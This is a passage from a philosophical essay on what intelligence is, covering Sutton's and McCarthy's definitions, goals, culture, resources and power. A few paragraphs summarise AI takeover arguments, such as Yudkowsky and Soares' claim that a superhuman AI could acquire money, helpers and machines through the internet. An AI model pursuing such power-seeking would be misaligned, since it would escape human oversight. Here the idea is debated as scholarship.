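Sutton's denial is hard to reconcile with his own view that having a goal depends on the observer. Suppose a programmer asks a language model to repair software that fails 12 of its 40 tests. If the model is good at this, she can easily and fairly reliably predict that all 40 tests will pass, but she would have no hope of predicting this from the model's billions of weights. For her, the model has a goal, just as a chess program does for a weak player.

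The best reply on Sutton's side is that she has a third option, to predict that the model will write what people usually write in that situation. If a model has learned only to continue text, and someone gives it the opening moves of a game between two beginners, she should expect more beginners' moves. If she assumes it is trying to win, she will predict its moves badly. If language models always behaved this way, Sutton's denial would follow from his criterion.

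But once developers have trained a model to succeed at tasks, assuming it will succeed often predicts its output better than assuming it will write what an average person would. These predictions are imperfect, as measurements of how fully models pursue a given goal show. Sutton's denial is therefore plausible for a model that has learned only from text, but wrong for many of the models people now use.

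He could still object that the goal belongs to the programmer. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replied that McCarthy's definition doesn't require the goals to be the system's own, since "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". This seems right. Nobody thinks a taxi driver's route-finding is less intelligent because her passengers choose the destination. The same commenter said bacteria have goals but aren't intelligent, though McCarthy could allow them a very small amount of intelligence.

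### From goals to learning

In 2026, Sutton talked less about language models' lack of goals and more about their failure to learn. His main complaint in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* was that a model's weights never change while people are using it. He still called having a goal "a central part of the mind". But he also called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that fluent use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", which is much more than a system that merely behaves would have.

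On 3 December, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behaviour. According to 黄, he said today's large models are "learned machines", not "learning machines", and therefore not truly intelligent.

This objection differs from the one he made to Patel. The chess program in his 2016 post had a goal, and he didn't ask whether it learned anything. If "adapting" means learning from experience, the new definition excludes a chess program with fixed rules. If it only means acting differently in different circumstances, the definition includes the chess program but also most language models.

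The stricter reading also risks denying that some people are intelligent. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, one reader compared language models to patients with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and thought that such people could still be generally intelligent. A patient who forgets every conversation may still solve a puzzle as well as anyone else.

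Still, Sutton has a good reason to care about learning. He thinks the world is so much more complex than any mind that nobody can prepare a system for everything it will meet. A new employee becomes useful by learning how her own clients and colleagues behave, which no general training could have covered. A model that can't learn this way will achieve less over a year than its first day would suggest. That is a reason to consider it less intelligent, but not to deny that it has any intelligence.

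### Prediction and understanding without a goal

A stronger argument for Patel's side is that predicting well enough takes intelligence, whether or not prediction is a goal. A model that reliably completes "387 times 46 is" with 17,802, and does equally well with any other two numbers of that size, must have some way of multiplying. One that predicts the results of new chemistry experiments must have captured something about chemistry. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that people who dismiss language models as "just next-token predictors" need to justify the dismissal further. The phrase describes the task a model was first trained on, but doesn't specify what the model had to learn to perform it.

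McCarthy's definition is more compatible with this view than Sutton suggests, because an ability can exist when nobody is using it. A locksmith can open locked doors even on her day off, when she has no wish to open any. Similarly, a system might have the computational part of the ability to achieve goals without currently having a goal, as long as it could adopt one. A system could then be intelligent without having goals, though using or measuring its intelligence would require them.

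A perfect predictor could take on a goal if the plans involved were short. A user with three options can ask what would follow from each and choose the best, so nearly all the work is prediction. For long plans, choosing becomes a problem in itself. Ten options at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ plans, and asking about them all at a million questions a second would take more than three million years. Someone has to decide which plans to ask about. The user could ask the predictor what an expert would do, which is roughly how people use language models, but then she is relying on an imitation of someone else's goal-seeking.

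Lecture slides from McGill University offer another argument for Sutton's side. They note that learning without rewards or correct answers "provides no goal for action selection", and that the world may be too complex to model fully without the focus that goals provide. A nurse attends to a patient's pulse and ignores the pattern of dust on the window, though a full model of the room would include both. Language models partly avoid this problem because people have already selected what to write about, and they write much more about pulses than about dust.

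### The dispute over general intelligence

The most prominent recent argument that intelligence doesn't require self-chosen goals appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI has reached that level. They define general intelligence as breadth (ability in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) combined with depth (strong performance in each).

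They don't rely on a single test. In an account for the University of California, Johnson describes three tiers of evidence:

- At the first, a system can hold an adequate conversation. In a study in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- The second requires expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and solving problems at PhD level in several fields.
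- The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues thought that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that no one requires that much of a person before calling them intelligent.

They accept that these models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted, as humans do". But in a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy" and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. As models become more autonomous, they will need more careful oversight, but on this view the added autonomy won't make them more intelligent.

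Will Conner, who commented on the article at Daily Nous, thought this was too hasty. He found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to apply knowledge from one field to another, form new goals when it meets new situations, and pursue them flexibly. If so, a system that only answers questions isn't generally intelligent, however good its answers are. Conner said he was no expert, but his point is a good one, because such a system could detect a fire and not report it unless someone asked.

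The oracle example shows that a system can be intelligent without starting things by itself, but not that it can be intelligent without goals. An oracle that reliably answers any question accurately has a goal by Sutton's criterion. Sutton therefore disagrees with Chen and colleagues less than he seems to. He requires a goal but allows someone else to supply it, and they deny only that the system has to supply its own.

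Conner's condition is already partly met, depending on which goals he means. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, distinguish the end goal, which a person usually sets, from the sub-goals that a system forms on the way. A passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and the taxi decides when to change lanes. If a fallen tree blocks the road to one bridge, the taxi forms a new sub-goal of reaching another. But it never decides that the passenger should go home instead. Chai and Railton point out that people also revise their end goals, and suggest that this makes them more flexible when circumstances change.

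### What the proofs of 2026 show

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had posted manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*.

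Sutton can explain these results. Finding a proof was the one goal he conceded that language models could have, and Lean provides the evaluation he thinks discovery needs. He also told Sequoia Capital that planning works in mathematics because people know the rules, so a system can tell exactly how each step would change the state of a proof. He thinks nobody has yet built a system that learns for itself an abstract model of how the world works and then plans with it, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute that.

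It does count against his broader remarks. Nobody could have produced this proof by imitating an existing one, because there wasn't one. If Claude's weights stayed fixed while it worked, as Sutton says they do when people use a language model, then a "learned machine" did something generations of mathematicians had failed to do. It would be strange to say no true intelligence was involved, and crediting all the intelligence to Alpöge doesn't fit his own account, in which he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

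The proof supports Chen and colleagues' view. In February they claimed only the first two tiers, and solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics seems to reach the third, at least in one field. But the proof adds little evidence of breadth.

The proof only partly supports Conner's opponents. A person chose the problem, and so did OpenAI when it drew up its list of 4,000. But a proof that long contains a vast number of intermediate results, and Claude had to keep deciding what to try to prove next. It must have formed many sub-goals that nobody had given it, though there is no sign that it chose the end goal.

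People who identify intelligence with understanding should be more cautious about attributing it to a model because Lean, a proof checker, accepts its proof. Lean checks that the conclusion follows, and would accept a proof that nobody understood. The model would give better evidence of understanding if it could pick out the few ideas on which the proof depends, or predict which of them would still work on a different problem.

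### Whether intelligence includes choosing good goals

Suppose a brilliant chemist spends her life making a poison to kill her neighbours' dogs. Some people would say that she can't be very intelligent if that is what she wants. Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom separates her ability from her goal. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he described cleverness as the ability to reach whatever target one has set, and said that it is admirable if the target is noble and mere villainy if it is not. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good target. What McCarthy called intelligence is very close to what Aristotle called cleverness.

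The Scottish philosopher David Hume went further and denied that reason could set goals at all. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he called reason "the slave of the passions". A woman can work out by reasoning that a certain road leads to the sea, but this won't make her take it unless she wants to go there. Hume allowed that a desire can be criticized if it rests on a mistake, as when someone wants a fruit because she wrongly believes that it tastes good, and that a person can be criticized for choosing means that won't achieve her end. Otherwise, he thought, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

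Sutton agrees with Hume. He told Patel that "the reward function is arbitrary", and that a chess player's reward might be for winning while a squirrel's might have to do with nuts, though he suggested adding a reward for understanding one's environment better. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

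The best-known argument against Hume comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and knows that the agony will hurt just as much. Parfit thought this preference was irrational in itself, and most people would agree.

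A follower of Hume can explain some of what is wrong without judging the man's ends. Suppose he has an operation booked for Wednesday, with an anaesthetic that will leave him slightly sore. On Monday he pays £50 to have it on Tuesday without one. Once the operation starts, he minds the pain as much as anyone would, so he pays another £50 to stop and come back on Wednesday. He has spent £100 to get the appointment he started with. Under McCarthy's definition, this can count against his intelligence, because his goals on Monday and Tuesday conflict and he undoes on one day what he arranged on the other.

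That explanation wouldn't cover a strange goal that never conflicts with anything. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on well-kept lawns. The man supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls called him otherwise intelligent, and surely most people would agree, even if they pitied him or thought him unwise.

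The choice of final goals is better called wisdom and kept out of the definition of intelligence. If intelligence included wanting good things, Kurzweil's claim would imply that the most powerful phenomenon in the universe is benevolent. Under McCarthy's definition, a very powerful intelligence might have any final goal.

### Vague and changing goals

Intelligent people do choose many of their intermediate goals, and Sutton wants machines to do this too. He told Patel how a distant goal can produce nearer ones. Someone who starts a company may not know for ten years whether it will succeed, but she constantly revises her estimate of its chances. If signing her first customer raises the estimate from 2% to 5%, the increase serves as a reward for whatever she did to get the customer, long before any money arrives. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports a July 2026 talk in which Sutton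 proposed leaving the definition of such sub-problems entirely to the machine.

Sutton's model for this is a baby with a pile of toys. As he explained to 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, the baby sets herself one small problem after another, and when she stops learning from a toy, she gets bored and moves on. He would like machines to measure their own learning progress and treat it as an internal reward. A baby's goals change every few minutes, yet an observer who knows this rule can predict fairly well what she will do.

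Adults' goals are harder to describe. Suppose a woman of thirty wants "a more interesting life". She takes an evening class in pottery, enjoys it, and at forty runs a studio and cares mostly about glazes. At thirty she had no goal involving glazes, and she couldn't have said exactly what would count as success. But she could tell that pottery was more interesting than watching television, and a vague goal needs only enough content to rank some of the options.

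The change is more of a problem, because it isn't obvious which goals her success should count towards. She may have had a single broad goal all along, to find something absorbing, and pottery was the means. But if we explain every change of goals this way, we end up with another goal that fits every possible life, like the utility function of the creature that only twitches.

It is simpler to accept that some people's final goals change, and to treat a goal as something a person has for a time. The potter's current goals are a good guide to what she will do this month, but not to what she will be doing in twenty years. Her intelligence can stay much the same as her goals change, because it was never limited to achieving the goals she had at the time.

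## Separating intelligence from resources, bodies and culture

The potter's ability to achieve her goals can also change while her intelligence stays the same. If she breaks her wrist, she will make fewer pots, and if she inherits a second kiln, she will make more, but neither event changes how clever she is. McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" clearly excludes the wrist and the kiln. It is less clear whether it excludes the languages, recipes and institutions that people also rely on, which consist largely of information but which hardly any of their users invented. Kurzweil can credit more of human power to intelligence if these count as part of it.

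### Ten billion dollars

Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* that ten billion dollars from Bill Gates would make him far better at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, but he doubts that anyone would call him more intelligent. He therefore proposes dividing an agent's optimisation power, which Yudkowsky measures in bits, by the resources it uses.

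Taken literally, the division overcorrects. Suppose Muehlhauser could achieve 10 bits with $1,000 and 30 bits with $10 billion. He would then score

10 / 1,000 = 0.01 bits per dollar before the gift

30 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.000000003 bits per dollar after it

By this formula, the gift would make him more than three million times less intelligent. Someone who managed a single bit with one cent would score 100 bits per dollar and beat him with or without the gift. The formula also needs an exchange rate between dollars, hours and kilowatt-hours, and there is no obvious one. It is easier to give two systems the same resources and see which does better, as chess tournaments do by giving both players the same pieces and time.

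Muehlhauser also compares people with Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, and WolframAlpha, a website that answers factual and mathematical questions. He points out that both would be helpless if dropped in a lake, while people cope almost anywhere. But a human brain without its body would be just as helpless there, so the example mostly shows the value of having a body, which his definition of intelligence is supposed to set aside.

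Money can buy thinking as well as kilns. If Muehlhauser spent his ten billion on a thousand good analysts, most of his gain would come from information processing in other people's heads. He would be no more intelligent, but his organisation would be more intelligent than he was alone. McCarthy's definition applies to either him or the organisation, as long as one specifies which.

Sutton's variant, "the domain-independent part", counts only some of the computation as intelligence. In the same 2023 abstract he divides an agent into four parts, all of which he says it has to learn: perception, a policy for quick reactions, estimates of future reward, and a model of what actions lead to. What the agent learns in each will differ between a kitchen and a chessboard, so the part that carries over must be mainly the method of learning. This definition makes sense for a researcher who wants to build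 a learner, but it leaves out a heart surgeon's knowledge of arteries, on which her patients depend.

### Changing only the controller

A controller is whatever turns a system's observations into choices, such as a brain or a program. One way to isolate its contribution is to change the controller while keeping the body, tools and surroundings fixed, and compare the results.

Suppose a hospital has two kinds of robot that carry supplies to its wards. The basic one can't use the lifts, so it serves only the ground floor. The other has an arm that can press the lift buttons. The hospital tries three programs in each. One takes requests in the order they arrive, one plans efficient routes, and one has memorised every short cut on the ground floor but never uses the lifts. These invented scores are deliveries per day:

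| | Takes requests in order | Plans routes | Has memorised the ground floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic robot | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Robot with an arm | 20 | 70 | 30 |

Replacing the first-come, first-served program with the planner adds 10 deliveries on the basic robot and 50 on the robot with an arm. Together, the planner and the arm add 60. If the hospital buys the planner first, the planner seems to be responsible for 10 and the arm for 50. If it buys the arm first, the figures are reversed. The economist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing joint gains would credit each with 30, but this divides the gains fairly without explaining how the robot produces them. Forty of the 60 extra deliveries happen only when the robot has both the arm and the planner.

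McCarthy's word "part" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that intelligence can be separated from the rest of the ability and measured on its own. The test measures the difference that one controller makes compared with another in a particular body and place. Even the ranking of the controllers can change between bodies. The program with the memorised floor plan is the best of the three in the basic robot but much worse than the planner in the other robot.

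Barack and Jaegle (2022) go further in *Extended Intelligence*, concluding that intelligence belongs to an agent and its context together rather than to the agent alone. They treat intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that an agent generally won't keep succeeding if its context changes. That context can include its environment, other agents, language and technology.

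The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, and chemists still call it soluble because they have a standard liquid in mind. Similarly, we can call the planner the more intelligent program if it does better in most of the bodies and buildings that matter. Somebody has to choose which ones matter, as with the environments in Legg and Hutter's score, and that choice could determine which of two closely matched programs ranks higher.

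### Bodies that do some of the work

In 1990, the engineer Tad McGeer described a pair of legs that walks down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. Its weight and the shape of its feet make each leg swing forward in time for the next step. A robot with stiff, badly balanced legs might need thousands of calculations a second to do the same thing. Two machines can therefore both walk even though one does a lot of computation and the other does none. Bruiger (2021) notes in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that much research on robots studies how the form of a body can take the place of an internal representation. However, a body's shape can replace computation only in conditions that suit it, and McGeer's legs fall over when they reach a kerb.

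Raising a chimpanzee like a child comes close to testing a different brain in the same circumstances, but the chimpanzee's body is different too. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home from 1947, and after years of training she could say about four words. Her throat and mouth, as well as her brain, could have limited her speech. Allen and Beatrix Gardner later taught another chimpanzee, Washoe, more than a hundred signs from American Sign Language. Washoe still fell far short of a child, so the brain matters a great deal, but Viki's few words had made a chimpanzee's brain look more limited than it is.

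An engineer can move a program from machine to machine, but Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, thinks this makes programs seem better suited to the test than they are. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), he argues that a program is a string of symbols that does nothing by itself. What happens depends on the hardware or other software that interprets it, and on the world in which that hardware acts. The same string could steer a robot safely on one machine and do nothing on another. He compares the belief that software has an intelligence of its own to Descartes' belief in a mind separate from the body, and concludes that claims about the intelligence of a program considered alone are subjective.

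This is close to Leike and Hutter's result that an agent's score can depend almost completely on the choice of reference machine. The problem is smaller for everyday software, because engineers work hard to make a program behave identically on different computers. Speed is the main exception. On a fast computer, a chess program that searches deeply might beat one that relies on quick judgement, but on a slow computer it might lose. It is therefore sensible to test a program and its computer as one controller, or to name the computer when reporting the result. The problem hardly arises with brains, since nobody can run one person's memories and habits on another person's neurons.

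### What stranded explorers didn't know

*Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella, 2024) describes the "gorilla problem", a common comparison in debates about AI. Humans and gorillas share almost 98% of their genes, but humans came to dominate the world, by this account because they developed much bigger brains. A machine more intelligent than us might then do to us what we did to gorillas.

David Chapman, in *Better without AI*, doubts the first half of the comparison. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies that greatly increased their power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. This goes too far, because people had fire long before that and had already reached Australia and the Americas, which no other ape has done. But he is surely right that brains didn't improve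 enough during the industrial revolution to explain how much human power grew then.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a more detailed case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people survive mainly because they learn from others, and that nobody is clever enough to work out from scratch how to live in most of the places people live. Patel put one of Henrich's examples, seal hunting in the Arctic, to Sutton. It takes many steps, from finding the seal to preparing the meat safely, and a newcomer couldn't reason them all out. She has to copy her elders and perhaps adjust a detail or two.

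Henrich supports this with the fates of European explorers. In April 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King returned from crossing Australia to their depot at Cooper's Creek, and found that the men waiting for them had left that day. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. Burke soon drove the Yandruwandha away, and the three men gathered and pounded nardoo themselves. They ate plenty of it but kept getting weaker. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and Henrich thinks the Yandruwandha made it safe by preparing it in a way the explorers didn't copy. Burke and Wills died within about ten weeks of reaching the depot. King found the Yandruwandha again, and they fed him until a rescue party came in September.

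This is almost a controller swap in reverse. The explorers and the Yandruwandha had the same kind of brain and body in the same place, but only the Yandruwandha had generations of local knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the explorers arrived exhausted and underfed, historians disagree about how much harm the nardoo did, and ten weeks is very little time for research. Still, the case shows that three capable, strongly motivated adults can fail at something that every local family manages.

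### Toddlers and apes

Learning from others takes ability too, and in 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared that ability in children and apes. They gave the same set of tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests covered space, quantity and cause, for example by asking the subject to follow a hidden reward or choose the larger amount. The social ones tested whether the subject could copy a solution, use someone's gaze or pointing to find something, and recognise what a person was trying to do. The average scores were approximately:

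| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did not lead in both columns, as they should have if human brains were simply better at everything. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with each other, and that these skills let a child absorb her culture, which then improves her physical reasoning too.

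Frans de Waal and three other primatologists replied in *Science* the next year that the comparison was unfair. The experimenters were human, so the children dealt with their own species and the apes with another, which matters more for reading someone's intentions than for finding a grape. That could account for some of the gap on the social tasks. It doesn't explain the more surprising result, that children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks. But we can infer little about adults from a tie at age two and a half, because adults' brains have had far longer to develop.

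### Whether culture is a form of intelligence

Someone who credits human power to intelligence can answer that intelligence produced the culture, since every useful method began with a person who tried something and noticed that it worked. Sutton made roughly this argument to Patel. He accepted Henrich's account of the seal hunt but called imitation "a small thing" on top of trial-and-error and prediction learning, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. His view seems plausible as advice about where to begin research, but it explains human power less well, because squirrels have had the basic kinds of learning for millions of years without developing technology.

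The answer also assumes that somebody understood each step, but Henrich thinks many traditions developed without that understanding. If families who prepare nardoo in a certain way stay healthier, and others copy healthy families, the method can spread and improve even though nobody knows about the enzyme. This process resembles the "generate and test" that Sutton once identified with purpose, so one could say that the community was intelligent in a way that none of its members was.

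Several researchers prefer to think of intelligence as partly social. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues criticize the dominant vision of AI for treating intelligence as autonomous when it is "social and relational". *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports on a Santa Fe Institute workshop in March 2021, where David Krakauer described how competitive Rubik's cube solvers improve in steps as a community. Someone introduces a better technique, everyone takes time to learn it, and performance then stays level until the next one. He defined intelligence as acquiring the rules and representations that make problems easier to solve, including rules that people get from their community.

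There is also evidence that the number of people in a society affects what it can do. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing tools that ten Pacific island societies had used before or soon after contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The sample was small and the pattern was loose. The Trobriand Islands, for example, had 8,000 people but only 19 kinds of tool. There is no reason to think that individual Hawaiians were cleverer than Malekulans. More people means more inventors, more teachers and less risk that a skill will die with its last expert. McCarthy could count all this as computation if he treated the whole society as the system.

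This reply weakens the claim about power by widening the meaning of intelligence. If intelligence includes everything that people have learned, written down and organised, then saying that human power comes from intelligence tells us little. To make the claim informative, one has to separate the stored knowledge from the herds, harbours and granaries that go with it, and accept that most of this "intelligence" is not in any one person's head. Kurzweil could probably accept both conditions, since he talked about civilisations rather than geniuses.

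### Intelligence and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), Patel recalled defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. He decided that he had defined power by mistake, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. In his view, power comes mostly from the trust and authority that get large numbers of people to work together, and Trump has it because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate.

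Patel left out the word "computational". With it, Stalin no longer ranks first under the definition, because the army and the secret police weren't part of his computing. The controller test partly confirms this. If someone else had taken over Stalin's office in 1940 with his authority intact, that person would have been immensely powerful too. But if the swap had happened in 1900, when Stalin was a clerk at a weather observatory in Tiflis, hardly anyone in his place would have gone on to rule an empire. His rise was due partly to luck, including a world war and a revolution, and partly to his skill at judging and outmanoeuvring rivals. The authority that counts as a resource in 1940 was therefore partly a result of that skill, so a measure that subtracts resources will credit less to intelligence the later its starting date.

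Patel also separates individuals from groups, drawing on the economist Garett Jones. IQ is only modestly related to a person's income, but a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well the nation does. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. National comparisons are weak evidence for this, because wealth also buys the schooling and health care that raise test scores. The Trevithick example doesn't depend on those comparisons, and it shows that an inventor's ideas can make other people powerful while he stays poor.

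The distinction between intelligence and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that people who want to know how AI will affect the world should study power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. Their reason is that humans have always gained power by using tools, including tools that do some of their thinking. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

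We can test this last point the same way, by comparing a person and a program working together with the program working alone. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a strong player could still improve on a program's moves. Now she rarely can, and if she copies every move, she adds nothing. She may still own the computer and decide when to switch it off, so she could hold the power even if the program has the intelligence. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power, but it casts doubt on their view that AI can't usefully be called more intelligent than the person using it.

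The distinction matters for safety because it affects where people focus their efforts. As dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will inevitably be more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and would put much of the effort into the institutions and rules that determine how much power a capable system gets.

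They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This matters because persuasion is an obvious route from intelligence to power. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes the prediction look less likely to hold, although a donation is a mild case of acting against one's interest and the prediction was mainly about teams with tools of their own.

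### How quickly ability turns into effects

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into three stages. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns them into products, and adoption happens when a person or company decides to use them. Each stage has its own speed limits, and they expected the full economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

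Despite the rapid progress since then, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026) that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call advanced AI transformative. But they give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs much faster but clinical trials take years.

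Suppose finding a drug takes four years, and testing and approving it takes eight. If AI cut the search to one day, patients would get the drug after about eight years instead of twelve. Speeding up the search further would save less than a day, while halving the time for testing and approval would save four years. Kapoor and colleagues therefore treat such a bottleneck as the "starting point" of the analysis, and ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who want to keep existing institutions as they are.

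*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) sets out the first of these extremes. On this view, AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, and the resulting systems will quickly surpass the most capable people at virtually every mental task. The world will change very soon afterwards, perhaps by a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Someone who holds this view can reply to the drug example that intelligence is for finding ways round obstacles, including bottlenecks, as James's frog did when it got out from under its jar. A superintelligent system might design better trials, build more accurate simulations of the body or persuade a government to change the rules.

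How convincing that is depends on the obstacle. There are ways round paperwork, staff shortages and badly designed trials. But learning whether a treatment keeps people alive for five years takes five years, unless something doctors can measure earlier reliably predicts it, and showing that it does also takes trials. Nobody knows how much of the delay in medicine, or elsewhere, is this hard to shorten.

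### Yudkowsky's case for intelligence

Yudkowsky has argued for nearly twenty years that people underrate intelligence because they think of it as something for passing exams. His essay *The Power of Intelligence* (2007) begins by describing the brain as an unimpressive wet grey lump. He writes that humans, soft creatures with large heads, built nuclear weapons and walked on the Moon, although an observer of early life on Earth would have expected the future to belong to creatures with claws, armour or poison.

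Yudkowsky then answers the usual objections. People say that success takes charisma as well as intelligence, and he replies that charisma also comes from the brain. They say that intelligence is no match for a gun, and he replies that intelligence produced guns. They ask where an AI would get money, and he replies that the first humans didn't start with money either. This is the same argument as the one about Stalin's observatory. Yudkowsky starts from a time when no one owned anything, so nearly every resource counts as something that brains produced.

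Humanity's progress from the forest to the Moon is a very good reply to people who think intelligence means book learning. But it overstates what one intelligent individual can do, because it took billions of people learning from each other over hundreds of thousands of years. The explorers Burke and Wills were far more intelligent than any other animal, yet they died after ten weeks in a place where other people were living comfortably.

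Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is a more formal treatment of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a system gets when it uses its thinking to make bigger, faster or better-designed minds. Human evolution is part of his evidence. Our brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but we can do vastly more, so he sees no sign that each further step in ability required a far larger brain. Henrich would attribute most of our added ability to accumulated knowledge. Once people could copy each other accurately enough for knowledge to build up, a modest change in the brain was bound to be followed by enormous changes in what they could do. If Henrich is right, improving the brain again might bring less than Yudkowsky expects.

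In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. They argue that an AI much better than people at both could use an internet connection to get money, helpers and eventually its own machines.

The evidence about culture is a weaker objection to this than it first appears. A language model begins with a large share of what people have written down, so it isn't in the position of an explorer at Cooper's Creek. It can also run as many copies at once. A reader who replied to Patel's essay imagined thousands of them working together, each with a great physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people. Such a group would have its own division of labour and shared knowledge, which are what made humans powerful. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ways companies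 normally do, rather than one AI to outthink the world. Either kind of group would still need people's trust, or a way to manage without it, and would have to learn by experiment whatever nobody has written down.

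## Kurzweil's argument that intelligence can outweigh physical forces

The need to earn people's trust and the slow pace of experiments may limit what AI can do for decades, but Kurzweil is describing a much longer period. He thinks intelligence will spread beyond Earth and eventually determine what happens to the stars. His argument includes dates and quantities, which make it much easier to test than the single sentence people usually quote.

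### The steps and the numbers

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out most of the argument, and he repeated it in his 2002 talk. The fullest version comes from Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*. It has roughly seven steps:

1. **Evolution produces intelligence.** Each stage speeds up the next. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, but *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands.
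2. **Intelligence produces technology.** A species that could both reason and grip things with its thumbs began to make tools, and then used those tools to make better ones.
3. **Information technology grows exponentially.** Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next.
4. **Machine intelligence overtakes biological intelligence.** Human brains stay about as powerful as they are, while machines keep improving.
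5. **Machine intelligence fills the matter around it.** Engineers, or their machines, turn more and more of the solar system into computers, and reach the limit early in the 22nd century.
6. **It spreads outwards at almost the speed of light.** Swarms of microscopic robots land in other planetary systems, copy themselves using local carbon, and receive further software by signals from home.
7. **It decides the future of the universe**, including whether the universe expands forever.

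Kurzweil measures the growth in calculations per second:

| | Calculations per second |
|---|---|
| One human brain | 10¹⁶ |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ |
| A one-kilogram computer that stays cold | 10⁴² |
| The physical limit for one kilogram | 10⁵⁰ |
| The whole solar system at that limit | 10⁸⁰ |
| The universe | 10⁹⁰ |

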